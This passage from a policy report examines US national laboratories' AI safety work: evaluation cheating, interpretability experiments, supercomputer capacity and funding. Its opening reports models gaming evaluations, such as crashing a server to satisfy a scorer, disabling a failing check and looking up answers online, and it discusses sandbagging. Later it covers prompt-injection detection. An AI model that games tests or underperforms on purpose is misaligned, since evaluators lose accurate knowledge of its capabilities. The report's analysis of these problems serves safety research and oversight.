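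The highest rate of cheating was on a private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to attack a server through a particular software flaw. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the model succeeded by cheating. In CAISI's example, GPT-4o kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server had gone down.

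On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating that CAISI found succeeded in at most 0.3% of the logs. On one, GPT-5 and o3 looked up solutions to hacking puzzles online. On the other, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check instead. These rates are minimums, because the search tool could have missed cases. Even the 4.8% rate would not make a weak model look dangerous, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

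Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one hacking puzzle without solving it, and none succeeded. More capable models may find better loopholes. In an experiment described in NIST's *Background*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests, where the only way to pass was to cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more.

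In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that every model the British institute had tested for cheating tried to cheat, including Claude Mythos Preview and versions of GPT-5. Asking the models did not reliably reveal these attempts, so evaluators have to examine what a model did.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the logs, closing loopholes and telling models clearly what they may not do. The same advice applies to Livermore's testbeds, where an agent might find an unintended way to satisfy the scoring program. CESER's announcement of Stormbreaker described no protection against this.

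Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, makes it look less capable, which is more dangerous in a safety test because the model could pass as harmless. Logs are also less useful for catching sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer in chemistry can look exactly like a genuine mistake, while a crashed server or a copied answer leaves a trace.

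## Interpretability experiments by laboratory scientists

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) and Argonne have published a few experiments that examine the computation inside AI models. The experiments address more basic questions than whether a model is sandbagging, such as whether researchers can use today's tools to find out what a model has learned and whether they can use the findings to control it.

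### Why researchers need access to a model's internals

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them in a series of steps, called layers, until it can predict the next word. An ordinary customer sends text to a company's servers and gets text back, but doesn't see the activations.

Interpretability researchers have to record the activations at a chosen layer for many inputs. To test what an activation does, they also have to change it partway through the computation and let the model continue. Some methods also use part of the model's parameters.

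A company's own scientists can do all this with its newest models. Outsiders need an open-weight model or the company's permission. Developers have often given CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, but these are not enough for this research if testers see only the answers. Companies have good reason to keep the parameters private, since anyone who has them can copy the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

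A single number in an activation usually has no clear meaning. It might be high for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. LLNL gives the example of a picture of a cat, with separate features for fur, pointed ears, paws and whiskers. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels, so people or software have to name the features afterwards.

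The autoencoder calculates the features *f* from the activation *x*:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = Df + c

It learns W, b, D and c by making this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how heavy it is.

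In this invented example, the activation is x = (3, 4) and there are three features. Every entry of b is −0.1, c is zero and λ is 0.2.

| Feature | Calculation | After ReLU | What the feature adds when it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×3 − 1×4 − 0.1 = −1.1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | −2×3 + 1×4 − 0.1 = −2.1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only feature 3 is active. The rebuilt activation is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), which is close to the original. The reconstruction error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, so the loss is 0.99.

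Setting feature 1 to 3 and feature 2 to 4 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but the penalty would have been 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Training therefore favours the single feature, even though it leaves a small error. If feature 3 were active mainly on pictures of cats, a researcher might name it "cat".

The directions in the last column all have length 1. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies the method to a physics model, imposes this rule so that a feature's size alone measures how strongly it is present. Without the rule, the autoencoder could also avoid the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the directions to compensate.

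Some autoencoders, including Livermore's, have no penalty. They keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the others to zero.

### Concept bottlenecks

With a concept bottleneck, people choose a list of concepts, and the model must score each one and base its answer on those scores. It might score a picture 0.9 for fur, 0.8 for pointed ears and 0.1 for feathers, and conclude that the picture shows a cat. A user who notices a wrong score can correct it and see whether the answer changes.

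This makes the model easier to control, but the bottleneck cannot reveal a concept nobody put on the list. That is a serious limitation for safety research, because the most worrying thing a model has learned may be something nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder could in principle find it, though somebody would still have to recognise what the feature represents.

### Livermore's test of 65,536 features

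In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues at Livermore and the University of California, San Diego, examined how many of a sparse autoencoder's features are useful. They studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and whose parameters OpenAI has published. They trained an autoencoder to turn each list of 1,024 numbers from one of CLIP's layers into 65,536 features, and gave each feature two scores.

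The first score was for interpretability. An automatic tool compared the feature's activity across many pictures against 1,197 named concepts, gave the feature the name of the concept that fitted best, and scored the fit.

The second score was for steerability, or how reliably changing a feature changes what the model produces. The researchers used LLaVA, an open-weight model that relies on CLIP to answer questions about pictures. They showed it a blank white picture, set one feature to a high value, and asked for a one-word description. The closer the word was in meaning to the feature's name, the higher the score. When they turned up a feature named "dishwasher", LLaVA answered "dishwasher", but when they turned up one named "rubble", it answered "shadow".

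| Interpretability | Steerability | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 12,348 | 18.8% |
| High | Low | 13,022 | 19.9% |
| Low | High | 16,403 | 25.0% |
| Low | Low | 23,763 | 36.3% |

LLNL's *CASC Newsletter* describes only about one feature in five as useful. That figure depends on the researchers' cutoff for a high score, which was the average. Some features will always score above average, however good or bad the whole set is.

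According to the table, 49% of the highly interpretable features were also highly steerable, compared with 41% of the others. Knowing that a feature has a clear meaning therefore does little to help predict whether changing it will change the model's output.

The Livermore result suggests that suppressing a feature for explosives may not stop a model from giving dangerous instructions. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment used images and amplified features instead of suppressing them. But Kulkarni and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same gap in language models. Because of that earlier work, LLNL's description of the paper as one of the first systematic evaluations of sparse autoencoders is fair mainly for models that process images.

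The researchers also checked whether the autoencoder had features for the concepts a user might want. It had one for 96% of the 1,197 concepts on the first list, but for only 28% of 20,000 common English words. It covered 73% and 55% of two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the picture collection they had trained it on.

Some concepts may be counted as missing only because the naming tool gives each feature a single name. If every feature for sofas fits the word "couch" slightly better, "sofa" counts as missing. This would lower scores most on long lists with many near-synonyms, such as the list of 20,000 words.

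### Combining the two methods

Kulkarni and colleagues then tried to fix both problems by adding a concept bottleneck to the autoencoder:

1. They ranked the features by the sum of their two scores, kept the best 30,000 and deleted the other 35,536.
2. They took a list of concepts that a user might want and removed those that the remaining features already covered.
3. They added a new feature for each concept still on the list. To train these features without human labels, they used a second version of CLIP to estimate which concepts were in each picture.
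4. They also trained the new features to restore information lost in the deletions, and to make their concept detectable in the rebuilt activation.

The combined system rebuilds the activation from both sets of features:

x̂ = D′f′ + D_c c₅ + b

Here f′ contains the 30,000 features they kept, and c₅ contains the scores of the five strongest named concepts, with all the others set to zero. A strict concept bottleneck passes all the information through the named concepts, but this system has a second route through the older features, so a user cannot assume the named concepts account for everything in the output.

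The researchers tested the system on two versions of LLaVA and on UnCLIP, which generates images. They used two measures of interpretability and two of steerability, and the table shows one of each. All scores range from 0 to 1. The steerability score for UnCLIP compares images instead of words, so it is not comparable with those for LLaVA.

| Model | Interpretability before | Interpretability after | Steerability before | Steerability after |
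|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.198 | 0.261 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 | 0.291 | 0.179 | 0.192 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.642 | 0.659 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The steerability figure seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. They report a 14% steerability gain for LLaVA-MORE, but the gain calculated from their scores is 7%. Correcting this lowers the average to about 12%.

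Most of the improvement comes from deleting features. In LLaVA-1.5, the average steerability score was 0.198 for all the original features and 0.263 for the ones the researchers kept. The new concept features averaged 0.231, so adding them slightly lowered the overall average. Removing low-scoring features raises the average, so the higher average does not mean that any particular feature became easier to steer.

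The new features scored much higher on interpretability, averaging 0.323. However, the researchers trained them on labels from one version of CLIP and scored them with a larger version, so the score would not account for any mistakes the two versions share.

Still, with this method users can now ask for a concept that the autoencoder missed and get a feature for it that is, on average, easier to steer than the original ones. Vivek Narayanaswamy, one of the Livermore researchers, told LLNL that the concepts an autoencoder extracts are often incomplete or not directly relevant to the user's problem.

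### Experiments on language models

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) is the most ambitious language-model study with authors at a DOE laboratory. The group, from Argonne, the University of Chicago and two other universities, studied Llama 3.3, an open-weight Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They wanted to cut the computation required by a technique called a lens enough to use it throughout a model of that size.

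A lens shows which word the model would produce next if it stopped at a certain point in its computation. It takes the activation *h* at that point, adjusts it, and passes it through the model's own final stage:

Q = softmax(U · norm(Lh + b))

U and norm are part of the model, which is one reason the researchers needed its parameters. Softmax turns the scores for all possible next words into probabilities, Q. The researchers trained L and b to make Q match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This requires no labelled examples, because the target is the model's own output.

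In Llama 3.3, *h* has 8,192 numbers, so a full version of L has about 67 million. Pettyjohn and colleagues restricted L to a simpler form with about one million, 98.4% fewer. This made it practical to use 482 lenses, or about six per layer, where the standard method uses one. The simpler lenses were less accurate. In a trial on GPT-2, a much smaller model, their most likely next word matched the full version's 89% of the time at the last layer, but only 57% of the time at the first.

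One of their tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read. The researchers used the lenses to record how the model's predictions normally develop from layer to layer on multiple-choice questions. They then checked whether the predictions developed unusually when a question contained an injection.

They measured success as the chance that the detector would rank an attacked prompt as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their detector averaged 0.997 on five tasks, but an earlier study had already reported near-perfect detection on those tasks. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.80 and 0.67 on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for an untrained lens. But a score of 0.67 means that the detector ranks the clean prompt as more suspicious a third of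 the time. If attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false, for the same reason as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

This is robustness research as well as interpretability research, because it concerns how well a model withstands attacks. It complements Oak Ridge's Photon, which searches for attacks that work. A method based on activations could in principle detect an attack before the model produces any output, but only someone with the model's parameters could run it.

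In a second test, Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for the parts of a model responsible for toxic language. In a model with 8 billion parameters, five attention heads (components that pass information between words) carried about 35% of the toxic signal that the lenses detected. The lenses detected the least toxicity in the output of another kind of component, but changing that output reduced toxicity more than any other change, including changes to attention heads. Changing the input to that kind of component, where the lenses had detected a lot of toxicity, made the model more toxic.

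Across six kinds of component, the correlation between detected toxicity and the benefit of intervening was −0.43. With only six kinds to compare, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 40% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the two are generally negatively related. It does show that the place where a behaviour is most visible may be the wrong place to change it, much as Livermore found that clear features were often hard to steer.

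The lenses were more helpful with questions that require a model to combine two facts. Models sometimes fail these because they do not recall the first fact, and adding it to the activations can help. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers got 82% of the greatest possible improvement when they used a lens to choose the layer at which to add the fact, and 66% when they added it at the last layer.

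Pettyjohn and colleagues used Argonne's supercomputing facility. They also ran eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, using 96 graphics processors. This showed that their software could run at that size, but eight steps are far too few to produce useful lenses. Meta released both Llama models in 2024, so even the larger one is well behind the models that companies were selling in late 2026.

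Livermore has also worked on ways to explore features that others have extracted. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses features from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google. The public Gemma Scope collection provides about 65,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 1.7 million in total, which is too many for anyone to look through.

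Their tool lets a user start from a list of concepts. It retrieves the features whose descriptions match and draws them as a network that connects groups of similar features. The network avoids some of the distortion in the usual kind of map, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can put similar features far apart. In one example, a node with features for sugar, honey and bees connected the food features to the animal features.

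In another example, a search for "fox" consistently brought up features related to Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Similar results could mislead a safety researcher searching for a dangerous subject. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their tool depends on descriptions that a language model wrote. They offer examples instead of an accuracy test, so the work shows that the tool can suggest ideas to investigate but does not establish that those ideas will be right.

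A third study, *Understanding LLM Behavior on HPC Data via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2025), examined how language models handle code for supercomputers. Menon works at Livermore. The tasks included completing parallel programs and finding data races, which are bugs where two parts of a program use the same data at once without proper coordination. The researchers switched off individual features of a sparse autoencoder to see which affected the result. This is stronger evidence than observing that a feature is active, because it tests cause and effect. The subject has more to do with making AI useful for programmers than with preventing harm.

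### Experiments on scientific models

The laboratories also use AI models that process scientific data instead of language. Livermore's team has started to apply its two scores to Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. According to LLNL, preliminary results show that only a small fraction of the features scored well on both interpretability and steerability, similar to the results for pictures. LLNL has not given the exact share.

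The autoencoders captured broad biological categories, such as genes and their protein-coding regions, but captured finer distinctions in what a piece of DNA does less well. A safety researcher would probably need those finer distinctions, since whether a gene makes a microbe more dangerous depends on its function. The team plans to add a concept bottleneck so that biologists can specify the concepts themselves.

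Such work is new enough that *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), a study of a fluid-flow model, reports finding no earlier attempt to use sparse autoencoders to adjust an AI model of a physical system. National laboratories are better placed to study scientific models than chatbots because they often build the scientific models themselves, which gives them full access to the parameters, and because they employ people who know what a sensible feature would look like.

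A method that works on a fluid-flow model may not work on a language model. A physicist can compare a feature in the fluid-flow model with a measurable quantity, such as pressure, but no instrument measures whether a language model intends to deceive someone.

### Who pays for the research

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme to develop technology for interpretability, control and robustness. The Pentagon's DARPA would lead the programme, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan included DOE only in a related proposal for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security weaknesses.

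It is unclear whether DOE has a dedicated interpretability programme. The funding behind these papers suggests that the laboratories' scientists have mostly worked without one. Both Livermore papers list support from the laboratory's discretionary research fund, a DOE scheme for early-career scientists and the National Science Foundation. The Argonne paper lists support from a DOE fellowship for graduate students and AuroraGPT, a project to build language models for science.

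Discretionary money lets scientists pursue a good idea without waiting for an order from Washington, but it also ties the research to the laboratory's other goals. The fund supported Livermore's work on CLIP as part of a project to adapt general-purpose models to specialised tasks. LLNL explains the research mainly by scientists' need to trust the AI models they work with. That goal is reasonable, and better tools for it may also help with safety, but it differs from finding out whether a company's newest model is deceptive.

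### How the laboratories compare with companies and universities

Searches under the names of Livermore, Los Alamos, Argonne, Oak Ridge, Sandia and Pacific Northwest find few published interpretability papers beyond the ones above. There are probably more, because searches match papers by subject better than by the authors' employers. The other 11 DOE laboratories may also have published some, and any classified work would not appear in the searches.

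Livermore's two main papers also come from a small group, since Shusen Liu and Kowshik Thopalli co-authored both. An interpretability method appears by name in one of 25 items in a list of AI news from LLNL. Most of the others concern scientific computing, conferences or the Genesis Mission. News items are a crude measure of research, but they suggest what the laboratory considers important.

Universities, companies and non-profits have led the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, has authors from Oxford, MIT, Anthropic and about 15 other organisations, but none from a DOE laboratory. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and several non-profits, and again none from a DOE laboratory. Author lists don't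 measure how much research each institution has done, but specialists apparently described the state of their field and its open problems without the national laboratories.

The companies' biggest advantage is access to their own models. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. In 2025, it traced how features in its production models combine to produce an answer. No outsider could have done either experiment without the company's cooperation. Livermore's work on Gemma 2 relied on features that Google DeepMind had already extracted and published.

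The laboratories' papers have mainly tested existing methods, made them more efficient or found new uses for them. This work is valuable, particularly because a company has less reason to publicise the weaknesses of a tool it uses to argue that its models are safe. Barez and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that ordinary tests miss, and warn that partly understanding a model can create false confidence. Evidence like Livermore's finding that clear features are often hard to steer could prevent this.

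LLNL reports that its team is exploring how to extend its methods to companies' proprietary models and to AI agents. That would require access that the laboratories do not appear to have had in any of their published interpretability studies. Los Alamos may be closest to having this access because it runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own supercomputer, where the parameters are presumably stored. But permission to run a model does not necessarily include permission to examine its activations, and Los Alamos does not appear to have published any interpretability research on those models.

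## Records of computing power, staff and money

The laboratories' published interpretability studies mostly used small or older models, but probably not for lack of computing power. DOE's laboratories have three of the four fastest supercomputers in the public rankings, and most such studies would need one of these machines for only minutes or hours, far less time than training a frontier model would take.

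### The machines

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year. In November 2026, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora came second, third and fourth, behind China's LineShine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). They had held the top three places a year earlier.

The speeds below are in exaflops (10¹⁸ calculations a second). El Capitan's speed comes from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and Frontier's and Aurora's come from News in the Channel's *Now 6 of the Top 10 World's Supercomputers have HPE-built Systems*.

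| Machine | Laboratory | Status in late 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | Ranked 2nd, 1.809 exaflops | The three weapons laboratories, mostly for classified work |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Ranked 3rd, 1.353 exaflops | Researchers from any institution who win time in a competition |
| Aurora | Argonne | Ranked 4th, 1.012 exaflops | Researchers from any institution who win time in a competition |
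| Venado | Los Alamos | Runs OpenAI's models on a classified network | Cleared researchers at the three weapons laboratories |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Ranked 14th, open to users | Genesis Mission projects |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Due in 2028 | Genesis Mission projects and other open research |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Planned | Weapons scientists, for classified work |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Planned | Researchers doing unclassified work |

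Lux is the first machine DOE has opened specifically for the Genesis Mission. Lux and Discovery are part of a $1 billion deal between DOE and the chip company AMD, according to Roach's (2026) *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* said that funded projects would start using Lux in October 2026, and Oak Ridge's supercomputing centre, the OLCF, now lists it as available. In July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for Mission and Vision, both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors.

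Lux's 14th place understates how useful it is for AI. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which many physical simulations need for accuracy, while AI training can use much less precise numbers. According to the OLCF, each of Lux's processors can do up to 5×10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, about 64 times the maximum of 7.8×10¹³ with 64-bit numbers.

AMD is also investing its own money in Lux. An Oak Ridge official called this "a true co-investment model" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*. Such deals bring new hardware to the laboratories sooner, but a company that helps pay for a machine may also expect some of the computing time on it.

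### How the laboratories allot time

A yearly competition called INCITE distributes about 60% of the computing time on Frontier and Aurora. It is open to researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories, including those outside the United States. Experts review the scientific merit of each proposal, and the facilities check whether it needs a machine of that size. A second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, favours DOE's own priorities. The directors of the computing centres give out the rest, often to teams that are preparing a larger proposal. Users who publish their results do not pay.

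These rules allow safety research but reserve no computing time for it. A study that needs a few processors for a week would be a weak candidate for INCITE, even if its question were important, because a smaller computer could do the job. The award lists sort projects by scientific field, so a safety project could appear under computer science with a title that doesn't identify it as safety research. This makes the lists a poor basis for estimating how much of the laboratories' computing time goes to safety.

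The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 to provide computing power to researchers who could not otherwise get it. It limited the pilot's first call for proposals to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including work on making models easier to interpret and less vulnerable to attack.

In May 2024, the foundation and DOE announced the first 35 projects. Eight received time on DOE systems, including Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer, since retired, and experimental AI hardware at Argonne. The other 27 used systems that the foundation supports. "Trustworthy AI" is a broad category, so not all 35 projects were about severe risks. But the call shows that the government can direct public computing power towards safety by changing the terms of a competition, without building a machine or passing a law.

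### How long a frontier training run would take

On a benchmark that mixes precise and less precise numbers, and so resembles AI work more closely, Frontier reached 11.4 exaflops and Aurora 11.6, according to IT Brief UK. Real training is slower than a benchmark, partly because processors have to wait for data from one another. Suppose that a machine of this kind sustains about a third of its benchmark speed, or 4×10¹⁸ operations a second. In a day it would do

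4×10¹⁸ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5×10²³ operations.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy all of Frontier for about 290 days. The INCITE competition distributes 60% of Frontier's time, equivalent to 219 days a year, so one such run would use more than INCITE's entire yearly share.

Many frontier models need less computing power than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new records.

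The figure includes both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this clarification of what the figure covers and quotes Anthropic as having used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ in many cases. A reply to the post points out that because the figure applies to "most" models, the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

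A model that needed a fifth as many operations would take 58 days on the same machine. This would still be a very large request, but DOE could grant it for a project it considered important enough.

The laboratory would probably still train a worse model than Anthropic's if it used the same number of operations with published methods. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, and companies keep many of their best methods secret. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that companies use for experiments before the final run.

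New machines could make the run much shorter. In October 2025, DOE announced that Argonne would get Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. Each can do roughly 2.25×10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the whole system would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. If Argonne builds Solstice as announced, the laboratories' main obstacles to training a frontier model would be methods, data, staff and competition for the machine from the scientists DOE is buying it for.

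### The cost of interpretability

Safety researchers rarely need to train a frontier model. Studying an existing one mostly requires running it and recording its activations, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The table uses rough estimates to compare several kinds of work on the same imaginary machine. The estimates for existing models assume that the researchers have the parameters.

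| Work | Operations | Time at 4×10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|---|
| Training run at the upper end of most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 290 days |
| Training the latent-reasoning model described below | 10²³ | 7 hours |
| Training the Gemma Scope autoencoders | 6×10²² | 4 hours |
| Running a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens | 1.4×10²⁰ | 35 seconds |

Gemma Scope, the collection of features that Livermore's researchers explored, is a compute-intensive example. Google DeepMind reported that producing it took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that the activations filled about 20 pebibytes of storage, or roughly 1,000 large hard drives. That is still less than a thousandth of the computing in a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

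National laboratories could be most useful for projects of this size. Few universities could store that many activations, but a laboratory that routinely handles simulation data could. The laboratory's supercomputer gives it little advantage in smaller studies, like Livermore's work on CLIP, because a university computer would be enough.

### A language model that reasons without words

Frontier's INCITE programme has supported research on new kinds of language model. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) used 4,096 of Frontier's graphics processors to train one such model, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. The group included scientists from Livermore and the University of Maryland.

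Most reasoning models work on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps. This model instead passes its activations through the same block of layers many times before it produces a word. It works as follows:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

p = C(sᵣ)

P converts the text *x* into activations *e*. The starting state s₀ is random. R is the repeated block, which updates the state *s* each time, and C converts the final state into probabilities for the next word. The number of repetitions, *r*, can vary between questions without changing the parameters. During training, *r* averaged 32, which is why such a small model needed about 10²³ operations. The model scored better on mathematics problems when *r* was larger.

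The paper is about making models more capable, but it also matters for safety. One way to supervise a reasoning model is to read the steps it writes. If a model does more of its reasoning in activations, a supervisor has less to read and depends more on interpretability. The work INCITE supported could therefore make future models harder to supervise. But Geiping and colleagues released their model's parameters, so other researchers can study how it reasons and use it as a good test case for learning to supervise such models.

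### A model shared by three weapons laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype language model called Chandler, using data that they do not share with one another. They used federated learning, which Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes roughly as follows:

1. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own computers with its own data.
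2. At the end of each phase of training, the laboratories exchange the updated parameters, also called weights, but not the data.
3. Software averages the three sets of parameters into a single model.
4. Each laboratory receives the combined model and starts the next phase from it.

If one parameter has reached 0.2 at Sandia, 0.5 at Los Alamos and 0.8 at Livermore, all three laboratories begin the next phase with the average, 0.5. Averaging works because all three copies started the phase from the same parameters. Two models trained separately from scratch might store the same knowledge in different places, so their average would probably be useless.

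NNSA's computing programme paid for the project, and Sandia led it. Si Hammond, an NNSA official, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data. Siva Rajamanickam, the project's leader, said that commercial language models often answer questions about NNSA's work badly because they have never had access to the laboratories' specialised data.

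This gives only modest support to Heidy Khlaaf's argument that Claude has no nuclear secrets to give away, because NNSA's scientists ask far more specialised questions than someone trying to build a simple bomb would.

Her argument would not apply to a model that NNSA had trained on classified data, because such a model could reveal secrets it had memorised. Federated learning does not completely prevent this, because parameters can contain traces of the training data. A laboratory that shares parameters with another could in principle reveal information it meant to keep. The team plans more research to make sure that the model learns from the data without memorising or reproducing it. This is an important safety problem for a weapons laboratory, which can study it with full access to the model.

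### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, Los Alamos and OpenAI agreed to install OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with about 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research*, up to 15,000 scientists would have access, including some from Livermore and Sandia. Venado was then due to move to a classified network.

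OpenAI listed cybersecurity, treatments for disease and the security of nuclear materials among the uses. As a safety measure, the agreement also included OpenAI's promise to review uses selectively and have researchers with security clearances advise on AI safety. This is supervision of how scientists use a model, not an independent evaluation, because the company that made the model does the reviewing.

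Los Alamos's arrangement with OpenAI removes two of the obstacles to classified testing, because the model is already in a secure place and people who know nuclear secrets can already query it. Los Alamos could use the same installation to test what the model knows about weapons, if the agreement permits this and someone assigns the staff and computer time. The figure of 15,000 scientists is a count of people who could use the model, not of people who have examined it for danger.

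### Money for science and money for safety

DOE announced $320 million for AI-driven science in December 2025, mostly for work at the national laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that this included $30 million for an Argonne-led group building AI models for science and engineering, and $40 million for four laboratories to set up the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to researchers.

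Not all of this was new money. The awards seem to have included programmes that DOE had already planned, and some competitions had opened in 2024. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission committed no funds. A budget law from July 2025 paid for some of the awards, so adding up the amounts below would count some of the money twice.

| Source of the figure | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
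| Budget law, July 2025 | $150 million | Preparing scientific data and developing self-improving AI models for science |
| Budget law, July 2025 | $115 million | Speeding up NNSA's missions with AI |
| DOE awards, December 2025 | $320 million | AI for science |
| DOE awards, October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger Genesis Mission projects |

In July 2026, DOE chose the first 278 projects of its Genesis Mission. National laboratories lead 87 of them, fewer than a third, and universities lead 168, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026). The laboratories may also take part in projects they don't lead.

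The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297. The 12 larger projects announced that October average about $13 million each. The first nine on the department's list concern fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth elements, enzymes, microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing, not AI safety.

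*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that at the July announcement, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission. A commitment is weaker evidence of funding than an award, and the total gives little indication of how much the laboratories have received. Microsoft added $60 million, including $40 million in credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years.

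Some of the mission's goals sound like safety research. One is to detect biological threats early and trace their source. This could reduce the harm from an attack planned with an AI model, but it would not show whether a model can help plan one. Another goal is to design weapons systems faster.

None of these announcements specifies an amount for testing frontier models or studying how they work. NNSA could spend part of its $115 million on such tests, since the money's stated purpose is broad. The laboratories' published safety research drew largely on other sources, such as their discretionary funds. The lack of a stated amount therefore doesn't mean that DOE spends nothing on AI safety, but the Genesis Mission's billions are not a safety budget.

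Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute at NIST in fiscal 2024. DOE's December 2025 awards for AI-driven science came to 32 times as much. The comparison is crude because supercomputers and laboratory experiments cost more than most tests of language models, and neither figure includes classified spending.

The mission's managers also have little incentive to spend more on safety, because none of its stated measures of success requires testing models for danger. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, told Congress he would judge its success by computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them.

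The lack of a safety measure is more worrying because some of the money is for "self-improving" models. Kaplan argues that developers must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. A model that updates itself with new results from a chemistry experiment is much more limited, but somebody still has to check that each update has not changed its behaviour in an unwanted way. This would be a natural subject for the laboratories to study.

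Spending on AI may also reduce funding for other research. The administration proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by 7% in fiscal 2026. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### Staff and security clearances

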